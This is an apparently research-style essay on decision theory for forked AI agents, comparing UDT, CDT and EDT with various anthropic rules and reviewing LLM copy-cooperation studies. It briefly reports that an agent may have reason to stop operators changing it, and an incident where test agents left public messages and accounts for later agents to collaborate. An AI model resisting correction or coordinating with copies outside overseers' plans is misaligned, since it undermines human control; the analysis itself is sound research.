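Copy 1 must work out what its choice implies about copy 2, which has a different input. If the copies always choose the same letter, copy 1 gets nothing whatever it does. If they always choose opposite letters, A and B are both worth $10, so it may as well choose A. Copy 2 reasons in the same way and also chooses A, so they get nothing. They would have done better to ignore their inputs and each toss a coin, which earns $5 on average.

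UDT 1.1, Dai's correction, sets the input aside and compares whole maps from inputs to outputs. There are four maps here, and the two that assign different letters to the two numbers are worth $10 to each copy. Both copies run the same code, so they break the tie in the same way, perhaps in favour of "A for 1, B for 2". Each then looks up its own number. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the value of a map f as

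EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E)

where M(f, E) is the probability of the course of events E if the agent implements f, and U(E) is its utility. The agent finds the map f* with the highest value and returns f*(X). The search does not depend on X, so an agent that remembers f* has to do it only once. If the builder runs the search before deployment and ships f*, she is back to optimising the policy directly.

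Some LessWrong readers replied that UDT 1.0 can also win this game if copy 1 believes that copy 2 will choose B whatever happens, and copy 2 believes that copy 1 will choose A. Each copy does then make the right choice, but the builder has solved the coordination problem herself and stored the solution in the agent's beliefs.

An agent with the same weakness can lose money even when there is no tie. Demski and colleagues describe an agent that presses a red or a green button, forgets its choice, learns that it is choosing for the second time, and presses a button again. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing for a mixture. Suppose the agent thinks it chose red the first time with probability r, and does not treat its present choice as evidence about the earlier one. Then its expected payoff is 5r dollars for red and 10(1 − r) dollars for green, so under UDT 1.0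 it presses red if r is above 2/3. If nobody had told it which time this was, it would have had the same input both times and pressed green twice.

This matters when a runtime writes labels into forked sessions. The labels help under UDT 1.1, because the forks can use them to divide the work, but under UDT 1.0 they can break the link that made the forks act together.

### How close the matched pairs come

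An EDT agent that uses GDH evaluates a change of action at every point of its information set, so it resembles an agent that follows UDT 1.0. In an earlier essay, Demski proposed that CDT with thirding, EDT with double halving and UDT 1.0 are equivalent. He was building on Jessica Taylor's proof that every ex ante optimal policy is consistent with CDT and thirding in what she calls memoryless Cartesian environments. In these, the world moves from state to state, and in each state the agent receives an observation and takes an action that can depend only on that observation. Caspar Oesterheld gave a corresponding proof for EDT with double halving.

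Taylor's proof assumes that the agent knows how the environment works and that the expected number of steps is finite. It also assumes a sharp boundary between the agent and the rest of the world. The model has to represent anything outside the agent that depends on its policy as a point where the agent itself acts. A predictor fits this model if it runs a copy of the agent.

In counterfactual mugging, for example, an instance that sees Heads may be the real agent after Heads or a simulation that the predictor runs after Tails. Thirding gives each possibility a credence of 1/2. Paying loses $10 if the instance is real and causes a gain of $100 if it is simulated, so paying has a CDT score of 45 and the agent pays. But if the predictor instead proves what the agent will do from its source code, without running it, there is no simulated instance. An agent that sees Heads then knows that it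 is the real one, and with either matched pair it refuses. An updateless agent pays whether the predictor uses a simulation or a proof, provided that it recognises that the prediction depends on its decision.

Dai's objection to Demski holds even where Taylor's assumptions are met. He changes the absentminded driver's payoffs to 1 for exiting at the first intersection, 0 for exiting at the second and 2 for continuing past both. Suppose the driver's policy is to exit. With CDT and thirding, he is certain that he is at the first intersection. If he continued just this once, he would exit at the second and get 0, so he exits now and gets 1. With EDT and double halving, he considers continuing at both intersections, which would get him 2, so he changes his policy. UDT 1.0 gives the same result.

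Dai concluded that the three differ in how well they can coordinate instances, with CDT and thirding the weakest. Neither matched pair coordinates instances with different observations. UDT 1.0 sometimes can, and the remaining cases require UDT 1.1. Demski accepted the correction. Oesterheld replied that he saw no good way to let EDT coordinate such instances, because the whole policy an instance prefers may depend on what it has observed. In his view, consistent preferences over whole policies require the ex ante standpoint.

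### Commitments that nobody has to write in

A builder might prefer UDT because she can't foresee every commitment that would benefit her agent. *Updateless Decision Theory*, LessWrong's reference article, points out that CDT and EDT agents refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging, although they would see the value of agreeing to pay if asked beforehand. The builder could add a rule for this case, but she would need another rule for each new case. CDT and EDT agents also have an incentive to rewrite themselves, which the article considers inherently risky.

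An agent doesn't have to be updateless to avoid making plans it will later break. Decision theorists call an agent sophisticated if it foresees what it will later choose and plans around that. A sophisticated agent knows that it won't pay after Heads, so it never plans to pay. Dai answers that it would still turn itself into an agent that pays if it had the chance before the toss. So although the agent is consistent, it doesn't endorse its own way of deciding.

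Demski and colleagues try to prove that an updateless agent has no motive to rewrite itself. They assume that the expected outcome depends only on a policy's effective behaviour, meaning what the agent outwardly does once any rewriting has taken effect. Under this assumption, a robot that rewires its circuits does no better than one that only pretends to rewire them and then chooses to behave the same way. So for every policy that involves rewriting, there is an equally good one that doesn't. UDT 1.1 compares all policies, so an agent that follows it never strictly prefers to rewrite itself.

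The researchers are not satisfied with this proof, because an agent that settles everything in one calculation never has to trust a later version of itself. A capable agent will have to do new thinking as it goes along. UDT 1.0 allows for that, but their next theorem assumes that the agent is free of coordination traps like the red button. This means that if some whole policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each action in that policy must also look at least as good when the agent considers it alone. They call this assumption "bold and unjustifiable".

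A further theorem for UDT 1.0 replaces that condition with several narrower ones. Each rewrite may change the agent's response to only one observation and may not force further rewrites. The agent knows that it follows UDT 1.0 but need not know which actions will result. But its estimate of how well its later choices will turn out must be at least as high as if it had already worked them out. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. They present all these results as sketches.

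The theorems show only that the agent has no reason to prefer rewriting itself, so it might still be indifferent between doing so and leaving its program alone. They also don't cover changes that an operator makes. An agent with no reason to change its own program may still have a reason to stop someone else from changing it, which Demski and colleagues treat as a separate problem.

### Carrying out a threat that has already failed

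An agent that follows *functional decision theory* (FDT) chooses the output of its decision procedure that would have the best consequences, counting everything that depends on that procedure, including copies and predictors. It generally does what it would have committed to in advance, so objections to FDT often also apply to UDT.

One of them is the extortion case from Conitzer, in which an agent causes a $1,000 disaster because an entity did not pay it $100 to refrain. By then the agent gains nothing from the disaster.

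A defender can reply that the disaster never happens with a perfect predictor, which always pays such an agent. Real predictors make mistakes, though, and the policy of carrying out the threat gains on average only if the error rate is below 1/11. An agent whose prior puts the rate at 1% adopts the policy even if the true rate is 20%, in which case it loses 120 on average. If an updateless agent is not paid, it carries out the threat anyway, whereas an agent that updated would at least take into account that the prediction had failed in its own case.

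The builder can prevent this, whatever decision theory the agent uses, by counting everyone's losses in the utility function or by forbidding disastrous actions. Both remedies work only if she has thought of the harm. The objection is stronger against UDT than against a table she computes herself, because she can read the table and remove the entry for this case, whereas a UDT agent computes its policy on the spot and nobody sees the entry until it acts.

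In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Wolfgang Schwarz criticises the standard that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use to defend FDT, which judges a pattern of behaviour by how well it serves the agents that have it. They disagree, for example, about a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. Schwarz holds that it is rational to take both boxes, because together they always contain $1,000 more than the one, even though almost everyone who takes one leaves with a million. A builder can agree with him about the person in front of the boxes and still install a program that takes one box, because she is choosing the program, and the predictor's decision depends on what the program does.

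### What the agent gives up by not updating

Martín Soto argues in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* that an updateless agent gains its consistency by giving up some of the benefits of information. His main example is the game of Chicken, in which each of two players can dare or swerve. Suppose each gets 3 if both swerve and −10 if both dare and crash. If only one dares, that player gets 4 and the other gets 1.

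A player who waits to see what the other does and then responds never crashes. But an opponent who knows this will dare, leaving the player who waits with 1, while a player who commits to daring may get 4. Committing to dare is better than always swerving if the player's prior probability that the opponent swerves is above 11/12. If two players each put that probability at 95%, they both dare and lose 10 each, although each has followed the best unconditional policy by its own prior.

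Yudkowsky replied that an updateless agent never has to stay ignorant. Learning, for it, means reacting to new information as its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but his concern is whether the agent should let its actions depend on what it learns. Doing so helps it respond well in some situations but lets others exploit it elsewhere. He knows of no rule for deciding this that works for every prior, so agents with different priors will decide differently and may fail to reach agreements.

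DiGiovanni (2023) similarly argues in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* that if two updateless agents both refuse to condition on the other's demands, they are back in a simultaneous game of Chicken, where each has an incentive to dare if it expects the other to give way.

This objection is weak when copies of one program share a prior and a utility function, because no copy gains by outmanoeuvring another. It becomes serious when the copies bargain with agents that other people have built.

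### The prior and the cost of thinking

Soto's objection applies even to agents with unlimited computing power. An agent with limited computing power has a further difficulty, because its prior has to cover mathematical facts as well as coin tosses. Before it has had time to think, its beliefs about what follows from what can be almost anything. Demski and colleagues warn that if the agent acts on commitments it would have made in that state, it is acting on basically arbitrary judgements.

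Demski and Soto built a version of UDT on logical induction, a theory of how a limited reasoner can improve its probabilities for mathematical claims over time. Demski and colleagues describe this version as not very good. Dai's original post also left open how the agent judges what follows from each possible output, and just supposed that it has a "mathematical intuition subroutine" for doing so.

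The calculation is also large. With two actions and n possible observations, there are 2ⁿ deterministic maps from observations to actions, which is about a billion for n = 30. An agent that reads text has far more possible observations, and if its memory has no length limit, the number of maps is infinite. UDT 1.0 compares only the actions available now, but the agent still has to predict how each one affects every other part of the world that depends on its program.

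The builder faces the same kind of search when she optimises directly, but she does it only once and can test the result. A thousand instances that reason updatelessly must each repeat the search, unless the first stores the answer where the others can read it. If they approximate in different ways, they may arrive at different policies.

### Committing in advance

DiGiovanni doubts that these costs are necessary. Before the coin toss, an agent that follows CDT can see that committing to pay is worth 45 and make the commitment for ordinary causal reasons. CDT agents that can read each other's code can also cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma if each runs a program that cooperates when the other's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Copies of one agent could use this method if they can inspect one another.

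A commenter called interstice asked whether a CDT agent that makes such commitments has simply adopted an updateless theory. Interstice argued that an agent that doesn't know which predictors it will meet has an incentive to commit to paying in all similar situations, and will end up with fewer resources if it doesn't. DiGiovanni answered that the commitment helps only where it influences what others predict. If an agent faces a single counterfactual mugging and never had a chance to commit, paying just loses the money. He expects selection to work against agents that pay in such cases.

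For a program, CDT with commitments is closer to UDT than it looks. The broadest commitment a CDT agent could make is to follow, from now on, whatever policy is best by its present beliefs, which is UDT with those beliefs as its prior. A builder can write this commitment into the code before any instance runs, and any predictor that examines the code will find it. The designs still differ when the prediction is based on something older than the commitment, such as last month's version of the agent. A CDT agent that commits today will refuse to pay a predictor who studied that version, because the commitment comes too late to change the prediction, but an updateless agent whose prior goes back further may pay.

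DiGiovanni notes that some reinforcement learning algorithms favour CDT-like behaviour in problems that resemble Newcomb's. A builder who trains an agent by reward instead of programming its reasoning directly may therefore not get an updateless agent, even if she wants one.

### Partial updatelessness

An agent can update on some kinds of information and not on others. Demski and colleagues use a variation on counterfactual mugging to illustrate which kinds it should update on. In their version, the coin is biased, every bias is equally likely beforehand, and the agent sees some practice tosses before the real one. How the agent should use this evidence depends on how the predictor decides.

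In one version, the predictor considers only what the agent would do after the practice tosses the agent actually saw. If h is the probability of Heads given those tosses, paying is worth 100(1 − h) − 10h, which is positive when h is below 10/11. After eight practice tosses that all land Heads, h is 9/10 and the agent should adopt a policy of paying. After ten, h is 11/12 and it should refuse. The agent uses the evidence from the practice tosses just as an agent that had updated on it would.

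In the other version, the predictor pays $100 after Tails with a probability equal to the agent's chance of paying, averaged over the practice tosses it might have seen. Before any tosses, the chance of Tails is 1/2, so paying after a particular sequence adds $50 times the probability of that sequence to the expected payoff and costs at most $10 times that probability. The agent should therefore pay no matter what it has seen, even ten Heads in a row.

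UDT 1.1 handles both versions without special instructions. The general principle comes from splitting the expected utility over the possible observations o:

E[u | φ] = Σ P(o | φ) · E[u | φ, o]

Here φ is the agent's choice of what to do after one particular observation. If φ makes almost no difference to the probabilities of the observations or to the expected utility after the others, only the term for that observation changes much, and the agent acts as if it had updated. How a fleet of customer-service agents treats refund requests after learning that fraud is common has no effect on what happens if fraud is rare, so the agents can update on the fraud rate. But if fraudsters study the fleet's program to decide whether to attempt fraud, the fleet's response to common fraud affects how common fraud is, and the builder should fix that part of the policy in advance.

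An agent with limited computing power can't always tell which kind of case it is in, so people have proposed simpler rules. One participant in the discussion of Soto's essay suggested updating on the results of computations but not on observations. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking clearly, and it still does well in problems like Newcomb's. It loses in a counterfactual mugging where a mathematical fact, such as whether a distant digit of π is even, replaces the coin flip. The participant accepted that loss because such cases seemed rare.

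Soto gave two reasons for doubt. It is not always clear whether a piece of information is computational or empirical. Other agents may also keep the advantage of committing before they have thought things through, and an agent that always updates on its own thinking could then lose to them in bargaining.

Another proposal, *open-minded updatelessness*, deals with possibilities that were missing from the agent's prior. When the agent becomes aware of one, such as a fair division it had never considered, it asks what a wiser version of its past self, aware of that possibility, would have committed to. It still doesn't update on information that would weaken its bargaining position. DiGiovanni accepts that this would prevent commitments made out of ignorance, but not conflict between two agents that each expect the other to give way.

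In a third design, a small, slow learner sets the long-term policy, and a faster system works out the details and follows the policy for a long time between revisions. A builder could act as the slow learner herself. She would let instances update on the facts of each task, but fix their responses to predictors and to one another and review those responses with each release. In counterfactual mugging, instances would pay as long as the current release's policy is to pay, even after seeing Heads. If the builder learned that the predictor's coin almost always lands Heads, she could change the policy in the next release. An agent that stuck to its original prior would not make that change itself.

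## Copies that do not act exactly alike

While a builder rolls out a new release, some instances still run the old one. Instances can also behave differently because one has read a long web page, lacks a tool that another can use, or runs on a compressed version of the model. The results for matched pairs assume that every instance in an information set follows the same policy, but these instances do not. They still resemble one another, so an instance that treats the others' choices as unrelated to its own also makes a mistake.

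Cooper and colleagues describe the cases between exact copying and independence with a *dependence function*, F, which maps the agent's policy to the policy of another system that resembles or predicts it. If the agent takes an action with probability p, the other system takes the corresponding action with probability F(p). An exact copy has F(p) = p, and a system that behaves independently of the agent has a constant F. The ex ante value of p is the expected utility when every other system follows its own F(p).

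### A predictor that is right three times in four

Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right 75% of the time and the visible box holds $1,000. Taking only the opaque box has an expected value of 0.75 × $1,000,000 = $750,000, and taking both has an expected value of 0.25 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $251,000. If the agent takes one box with probability p, the chance that the opaque box is full is F(p) = 0.25 + 0.5p.

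A predictor that sometimes simulates the agent would produce the same F. It tosses a fair coin. After Heads it fills the box at random, and after Tails it runs a simulation and fills the box if the simulated agent takes one box. An instance facing the boxes could then be the real agent after Heads, the real agent after Tails or the simulation after Tails. These are equally frequent, so an instance that uses GT gives each a credence of 1/3. Taking one box gains $1,000,000 if the instance is the simulation and loses $1,000 if it is real. By CDT the advantage is

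⅓ · 1,000,000 − ⅔ · 1,000 ≈ 332,667

There are 3/2 instances on average, and 3/2 × $332,667 is $499,000, which is the difference between the two policies. CDT with GT therefore chooses one box, although in half of all cases the prediction has nothing to do with the agent.

The calculation assumes that a simulated instance cares how much money the real one gets. If each instance cared only about itself, a simulated one would gain nothing from a full box, and a CDT agent would take both boxes again.

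### A twin who resembles without copying

Cooper and colleagues' main example is a Prisoner's Dilemma between identical twins, Dorothea and Theodora. Theodora takes a drug that stops her forming memories, and she decides on two separate awakenings. She counts as defecting if she defects on either. Dorothea gets 3 if both twins cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if only she defects and 0 if only she cooperates. Theodora's cooperation therefore raises Dorothea's payoff by 3 whatever Dorothea does, and Dorothea's own cooperation lowers it by 2 whatever Theodora does.

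Dorothea believes that if she cooperates with probability p, Theodora will cooperate at each awakening with probability

F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

This is 1/6 at p = 0, 1/2 at p = 1/2 and 5/6 at p = 1. Theodora is the more indecisive twin, so even if Dorothea is certain to cooperate, Theodora may not. The ex ante value for Dorothea is

U(p) = 3F(p)² + 2(1 − p)

The square is there because Theodora has to cooperate twice.

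The same F arises if Theodora runs three simulations of Dorothea at each awakening and usually follows the majority. At least two of three independent simulations cooperate with probability 3p²(1 − p) + p³ = 3p² − 2p³. If Theodora does what the majority did with probability 5/6 and the opposite with probability 1/6, she cooperates with probability

1/6 + (5/6 − 1/6)(3p² − 2p³) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

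Each awakening uses three simulations, so there are six simulated Dorotheas and one real one. Under GT, her credence is 1/7 that she is the real Dorothea and 6/7 that she is a simulation.

If she is a simulation, her choice changes the majority only when the other two split, which has probability 2p(1 − p). It then shifts Theodora's chance of cooperating at that awakening by 2/3. The shift is worth 3 if Theodora also cooperates at the other awakening, which has probability F(p). If Dorothea is herself, cooperating costs 2. The CDT advantage of cooperating is therefore

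(6/7) · 4p(1 − p)F(p) − (1/7) · 2

Multiplying this by seven gives the slope of U, which is zero at p ≈ 0.36 and p ≈ 0.88. The slope is negative at p = 0, so a Dorothea who always defects has no reason to change. CDT with GT accepts all three policies. The best is p ≈ 0.88, worth about 2.19. Always defecting is worth 2.08, and p ≈ 0.36 is the worst policy of all, worth about 1.68.

Always cooperating is also worth 2.08. When p is close to 1, all three simulations almost certainly cooperate, so one defection would hardly ever change the majority, but each time the real Dorothea cooperates, she still loses 2. She therefore does best by defecting about one time in eight. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, similarly finds that in Newcomb's problem, the person choosing may do best to choose at random if the predictor runs several somewhat unreliable simulations.

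A builder who mistakes Theodora for an exact copy will have Dorothea always cooperate and expect a payoff of 3. A builder who thinks the twins are unrelated will have her always defect. With these payoffs, both mistakes lower the expected payoff by the same amount, about 0.11.

### Weights instead of simulations

A finite number of simulations can reproduce F only if F is a polynomial in the action probabilities that can be written without negative coefficients. In a second version of the example, Dorothea takes a medication that makes her choose at random one time in five, so she cooperates with probability 0.8p + 0.1. Theodora cooperates at each awakening with probability √(0.8p + 0.1), which isn't a polynomial.

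Theodora could approximate this by running N simulations and applying F to the share of them that cooperate. The approximation improves as N grows, but the real Dorothea is then one of 2N + 1 instances, so Dorothea becomes more certain that she is not the real one.

*Generalised generalised thirding* (GGT) avoids this by using weights in place of simulations. Suppose the agent shifts its policy π by a small amount ε towards action a. The policy of another system then changes by

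ε · ρ · (τ(a) − F(π))

where τ(a) is the policy that the other system moves towards and ρ is the speed at which it moves. GGT multiplies the frequency of each decision point h by the weight of the system that acts there:

P_GGT(h | π) = ρ(h) · P(h | π) / Σ ρ(h′) · P(h′ | π)

The sum runs over all decision points h′, including those of the other systems. When the agent considers that it might be at another system's decision point, it treats taking a as making that system follow τ(a). For an exact copy, ρ can be 1 and τ(a) is a, which gives ordinary GT. An unrelated system can have weight 0, in which case the agent gives no credence to being that system.

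Suppose Dorothea's policy in the medication version is to cooperate every time. A weight of 1 at each of the three decision points is valid for this policy, so her credence is 1/3 that she is herself and 2/3 that she is Theodora. If she is herself, cooperating lowers her expected payoff by 2 × 0.8 = 1.6, since the medication sometimes overrides her choice. If she is Theodora, cooperating raises the chance that both awakenings cooperate by 0.4, which is worth 1.2. Cooperating has an expected advantage of ⅔ · 1.2 − ⅓ · 1.6 ≈ 0.27, so she keeps cooperating. This is also the best policy, because the ex ante value, 2.1 + 0.8p, is highest at p = 1.

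Cooper and colleagues prove that this works whenever F is differentiable (has a well-defined slope everywhere). A CDT agent with GGT accepts a policy exactly when no small shift of probability gives a first-order gain in ex ante value. Every ex ante optimal policy passes this test, but as with GT, inferior policies can pass too, including 0 and 0.36 in the original example.

The credences are partly arbitrary. If Theodora ran a fourth simulation at each awakening and ignored the result, Dorothea's credence in being herself would fall from 1/7 to 1/9, but the acceptable policies would stay the same. GGT credences can also conflict with what an instance sees. If a fork labelled 1 influences what a fork labelled 2 does, the instance that reads "1" gives some credence to being at fork 2's decision point. Cooper and colleagues allow this deliberately, because if twins in a Prisoner's Dilemma wore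 different-coloured shoes and each were certain which twin she was, CDT could not reach the best policy.

Like the matched pairs, GGT considers one observation at a time, so it can miss improvements that require two forks to change together.

### Jumps and shared random numbers

GGT fails if F has a jump discontinuity. For example, Cooper and colleagues describe a bottle of wine that a predictor has poisoned if the agent would drink it with any probability above zero. Drinking good wine is worth 1, drinking poisoned wine −100, and leaving the bottle 0. The best policy is never to drink. But an agent that expects to follow this policy knows that the wine is good, so under CDT it should drink.

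No reasonable rule for assigning credences fixes this. The proof covers every rule that gives some credence to being an exact copy whenever one may exist, treats the agent's action there as making that action more likely, and gives no credence to impossible situations. Software can easily produce such jumps. For example, a security scanner that blocks any program containing a certain call treats a one-in-a-million chance of using the call very differently from no chance.

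The results also require the systems to randomise independently, given their policies. Suppose an agent can pay $1 to take one of two boxes, or take neither. A predictor has simulated the agent and put $3 in the box the simulated agent did not take, or in a random box if it took neither. If the agent and its simulation randomise independently, the best policy is to pick a box by tossing a coin, which has an expected value of ½ · 3 − 1 = $0.50.

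If the simulation and the real agent share a random seed, as forks can when they inherit saved state, any box the agent takes is empty, so the best policy is to take neither. CDT still recommends taking a box, because the box the simulation is less likely to have taken has at least an even chance of holding the $3. An agent that follows this reasoning loses $1 every time. The builder can avoid the problem by giving each fork a fresh seed, but she can't do that for a predictor's private copy.

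### Estimating how far the copies agree

EDT, direct optimisation and updateless reasoning don't need weights, but they do need an estimate of how strongly the copies' choices are correlated. With imperfect copies, an EDT instance considering action probabilities α has to assume that the other copies move to F(α), rather than make the same change as it does. If Dorothea scores α this way, she maximises U(p) directly and finds 0.88.

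The extension is less safe when the other copy affects whether the instance exists. Suppose an earlier fork with a different label chooses to work carefully or fast, and a later fork faces the same choice and tends to choose the same way. The operator always launches the later fork if the earlier one works carefully, but only a tenth of the time if it works fast. Once launched, the later fork earns 5 by working fast and 3 by working carefully. An EDT instance that has been launched takes its launch as given, compares 5 with 3, and works fast. But if the forks choose alike, working fast is worth only 0.5 ex ante, while working carefully is worth 3. The proof for EDT with GDH relies on the agent's choice having no effect on whether it reaches its information set. Here the later fork's choice is correlated with the earlier fork's choice, which does have such an effect.

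A builder who optimises the policy directly can put F into the formula for the ex ante value. She needs an estimate for forks that she can't update, such as an old release on customers' machines, but not for forks that she programs herself, because she can write each of those forks' part of the policy separately.

Dai's formulation covers copies that run the same program. A patched version is a different program, so an updateless agent has to estimate from its prior how much one program's output reveals about the other's.

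Logs alone can be misleading about F. Two forks can agree 82% of the time without any link between their choices, if each independently approves 90% of requests at random. To see whether the forks' policies change together, the builder has to vary the policy, perhaps by retraining the shared model to approve less and checking whether both forks do. The result depends on what she changes, because an edit to the shared weights may affect both forks, while an edit to one fork's instructions leaves the other unchanged.

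Neal's objection concerns correlations of this last kind. EDT recommends taking only the opaque box if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time, and a predictor might achieve that using statistical patterns in people's age, grades or birthplace. Neal argues that someone facing such a predictor should take both boxes, as CDT recommends, and should also defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In his view, only a predictor that simulates the person's thoughts gives a reason to take one box, and near-perfect prediction is possible only with such simulations. A builder who changes two forks at once does not need to settle this dispute, because she causes both changes. It matters when an instance deals with a similar agent that someone else controls.

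### Assuming agreement that is not there

Suppose two forks each hold one half of a database change. If both apply their halves, the owner gains 6. If only one does, the owner loses 3 because an engineer has to undo the change. If neither does, nothing happens. The forks can't communicate. The second fork runs an older version that applies its half 10% of the time, whatever the first one does, but the builder assumes that the two always choose alike.

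| Policy of the first fork | Value if the second fork is an exact copy | Value if the second fork applies its half 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Always apply | 6 | −2.1 |
| Always hold back | 0 | −0.3 |

The builder ships "always apply" expecting 6, but gets 0.1 × 6 − 0.9 × 3 = −2.1. An EDT instance or an updateless agent that assumes perfect agreement would also choose to apply. CDT with GT accepts that policy too, but it would also accept always holding back, because a fork that expects the other to hold back sees only a loss in acting alone.

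If the builder thinks there is a probability q that the second fork is an exact copy, and otherwise it acts at its fixed rate, applying is better when

6q − 2.1(1 − q) > −0.3(1 − q)

or when q is above 3/13, about 23%. Here even weak agreement justifies acting. If a half-finished change costs 30 instead of 3, q has to be above about 80%. The builder therefore needs a precise estimate mainly when an uncoordinated action would be expensive.

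### How language models treat their copies

If the instances are language models, they may have their own assumptions about how agents similar to them behave. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma. They told each model how similar the other player was to it, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points, and sampled ten decisions at each level.

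When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected almost every time. When the prompt gave a similarity score, six models (Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B) never cooperated at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, even 100%, and its written reasoning tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80%, in seven cases out of ten, but its rate then fell back to zero. GPT-4o acted more or less at random throughout. A builder who assumes that "the same reasoning" leads every model to cooperate would be wrong about at least two of the nine.

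Kundu and colleagues also propose a theory of how players should use a similarity score. A player considering a switch to another strategy assumes that the other player will make the same switch with probability b and otherwise keep its current strategy. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that Conitzer and Oesterheld use, with payoffs of 3, 1, 4 and 0, a player who leaves mutual cooperation expects 4(1 − b) + b = 4 − 3b, which is less than 3 if b is above 1/3. In Kundu and colleagues' own version of the game, the threshold is 1/2, so most of the models cooperated only at higher similarity than the theory requires.

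The theoretical guarantee weakens as the number of copies grows. Kundu and colleagues prove that, for n players with the same b between each pair, an equilibrium can fall short of the best shared policy by at most a fraction 1 − bⁿ⁻¹ of the payoff range. At b = 0.95, this bound is 5% for two copies, 37% for ten and over 99% for a hundred. The actual shortfall may be smaller, but cooperation also became much harder to achieve in their experiments with more than two players.

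The models often failed to recognize when a similarity score was meaningless. Kundu and colleagues told five models that the score came from a particular test, such as a set of moral dilemmas or questions about Newcomb's problem, and the choice of test barely affected their decisions. In two conditions, the test was a series of random die rolls or coin tosses. Only DeepSeek and Gemma treated these scores as noise, and even they cooperated in about 25% and 67% of cases, respectively, when the score was 100%. Anyone who can insert a similarity score into an agent's input may therefore be able to make it cooperate.

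The researchers then calculated real similarity scores for pairs of models from their answers to 150 questions from each of four tests. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the answers differed so much that the models defected almost every time. When a model instead read the other's answers and reasoning, it judged the two to be much more alike, and cooperation rose.

This part of the study mostly paired different models, whereas *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) examines copies of a single model playing each other. The copies did well in games where both players gain by choosing the same thing, because two copies tend to settle on the same obvious option. They did badly when they had to choose differently, since they had no way to tell which copy should do what. Larger models were no better at choosing differently, and some models' advantage in two-player games did not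 carry over cleanly to teams.

Shared identity may also affect models' cooperation less than shared reasoning does. Kundu and colleagues cite 2026 work by Za, Panos and Cuheln, who told agents whether the other player would reach the same conclusion. Cooperation depended on that expectation rather than on whether the players were the same model. They also cite evaluations by Oesterheld and others in 2025, and by Anthropic in 2026, which found that more capable models have attitudes more favourable to EDT. If that trend continues, a forked agent may increasingly expect its copy to act as it does, and a builder who has let the versions diverge would have to tell it how far that expectation holds.

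## When the agent is wrong about where it is or how many copies exist

A forked agent may know exactly how its copies behave and still be wrong about how many are running, which of them it is, or whether it is in a test. The loss from such an error depends on where it enters the calculation. In the driving assistant example, if a firm intervention gains 3 on each of a careless driver's two calls and loses 5 on a careful driver's only call, always intervening firmly gains 0.5 more per car on average than always intervening gently.

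### A wrong number in the model

Suppose the maker believes that a careless driver needs the assistant only once, and programs it accordingly. An assistant that uses CDT with GT gives a careless driver a credence of 1/2 and calculates ½ · 3 − ½ · 5 = −1. An assistant that uses EDT with GDH has the same credence, counts one call per driver and also gets −1. A maker who optimises the policy before deployment gets −1 per car, as does an updateless assistant that uses the maker's prior. All four choose gentle interventions and forgo 0.5 per car. Their agreement is no evidence that the choice is right, because they all start from the same wrong number of calls.

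With these payoffs, every design needs only the average number of calls from a careless driver, and firm interventions are worthwhile if that average is above 5/3. The maker can check her figure without giving the assistant a memory by keeping a single count of calls for the whole fleet, which records nothing about any one owner. If she were right, a thousand cars would produce a thousand calls over their lifetimes, but they produce 1,500. She would still have to find out which drivers make the extra calls.

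A wrong count can do far more harm when copies get in one another's way. Suppose any copy of an agent can post a public correction, and the owner gains 1 if exactly one copy posts it and nothing otherwise. The copies can't communicate, so each posts with probability p, and the best p is 1 divided by the number of copies. With the best p, ten copies succeed 39% of the time and a hundred succeed 37% of the time. If p is set for ten copies when a hundred are running, about ten post on average, and the chance that exactly one does is 0.03%. If p is set for a hundred when ten are running, the chance is 9%. A builder who thinks the two numbers equally likely should set p at about 0.013, close to the best value for a hundred copies.

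An instance can also be wrong about which copy it is. Take the two numbered copies that each get $10 if one chooses A and the other B. The best rule is A for copy 1 and B for copy 2. Now suppose that a faulty runtime leaves the parent's label in place with probability e, so that both copies read "1". Following the labels then earns each copy 10(1 − e) dollars on average. A copy that reads "1" could hedge by choosing A with some probability a, which makes the expected payoff

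10(1 − e)a + 20e · a(1 − a)

This is still highest at a = 1 for any e up to 1/3. A builder who ignores an occasional faulty label therefore still chooses the best policy but misjudges how much it will earn. If half of all forks carry the wrong label, the best a is 3/4, which earns $5.63, compared with $5 at a = 1.

Builders may also overestimate how isolated the copies are. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity test in July 2026 in which the agents had internet access. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. An evaluator who treats such runs as separate trials is mistaken, because a public website gave the agents an unplanned shared memory.

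### A wrong credence

Now suppose the model of the world is right and only the instance's credence is off, perhaps because it reads too much into a clue. Let c be its credence in a careless driver. With CDT, a firm intervention is worth 3c − 5(1 − c), which is positive if c is above 5/8. GT gives c = 2/3, so c can fall by 1/24 before the intervention stops being worthwhile. With EDT, the intervention is worth 6c − 5(1 − c), which is positive if c is above 5/11. GDH gives c = 1/2, so c can fall by 1/22.

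Both margins are a little over four percentage points, so a credence that is five points too low makes either assistant intervene gently, which loses 0.5 per car. A credence that is too high does no harm, because the assistant already intervenes firmly. If the harm to a careful driver were 7 instead of 5, gentle interventions would be better, and the harmful error would be a credence that is too high.

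Pairing GT with CDT leaves the same margin, expressed as odds, as pairing GDH with EDT. GT gives odds of 2 to 1 that the driver is careless, and CDT requires 5 to 3. GDH gives even odds, and EDT requires 5 to 6. In each pair, the odds given are 1.2 times the odds required, because each pair counts the two calls exactly once.

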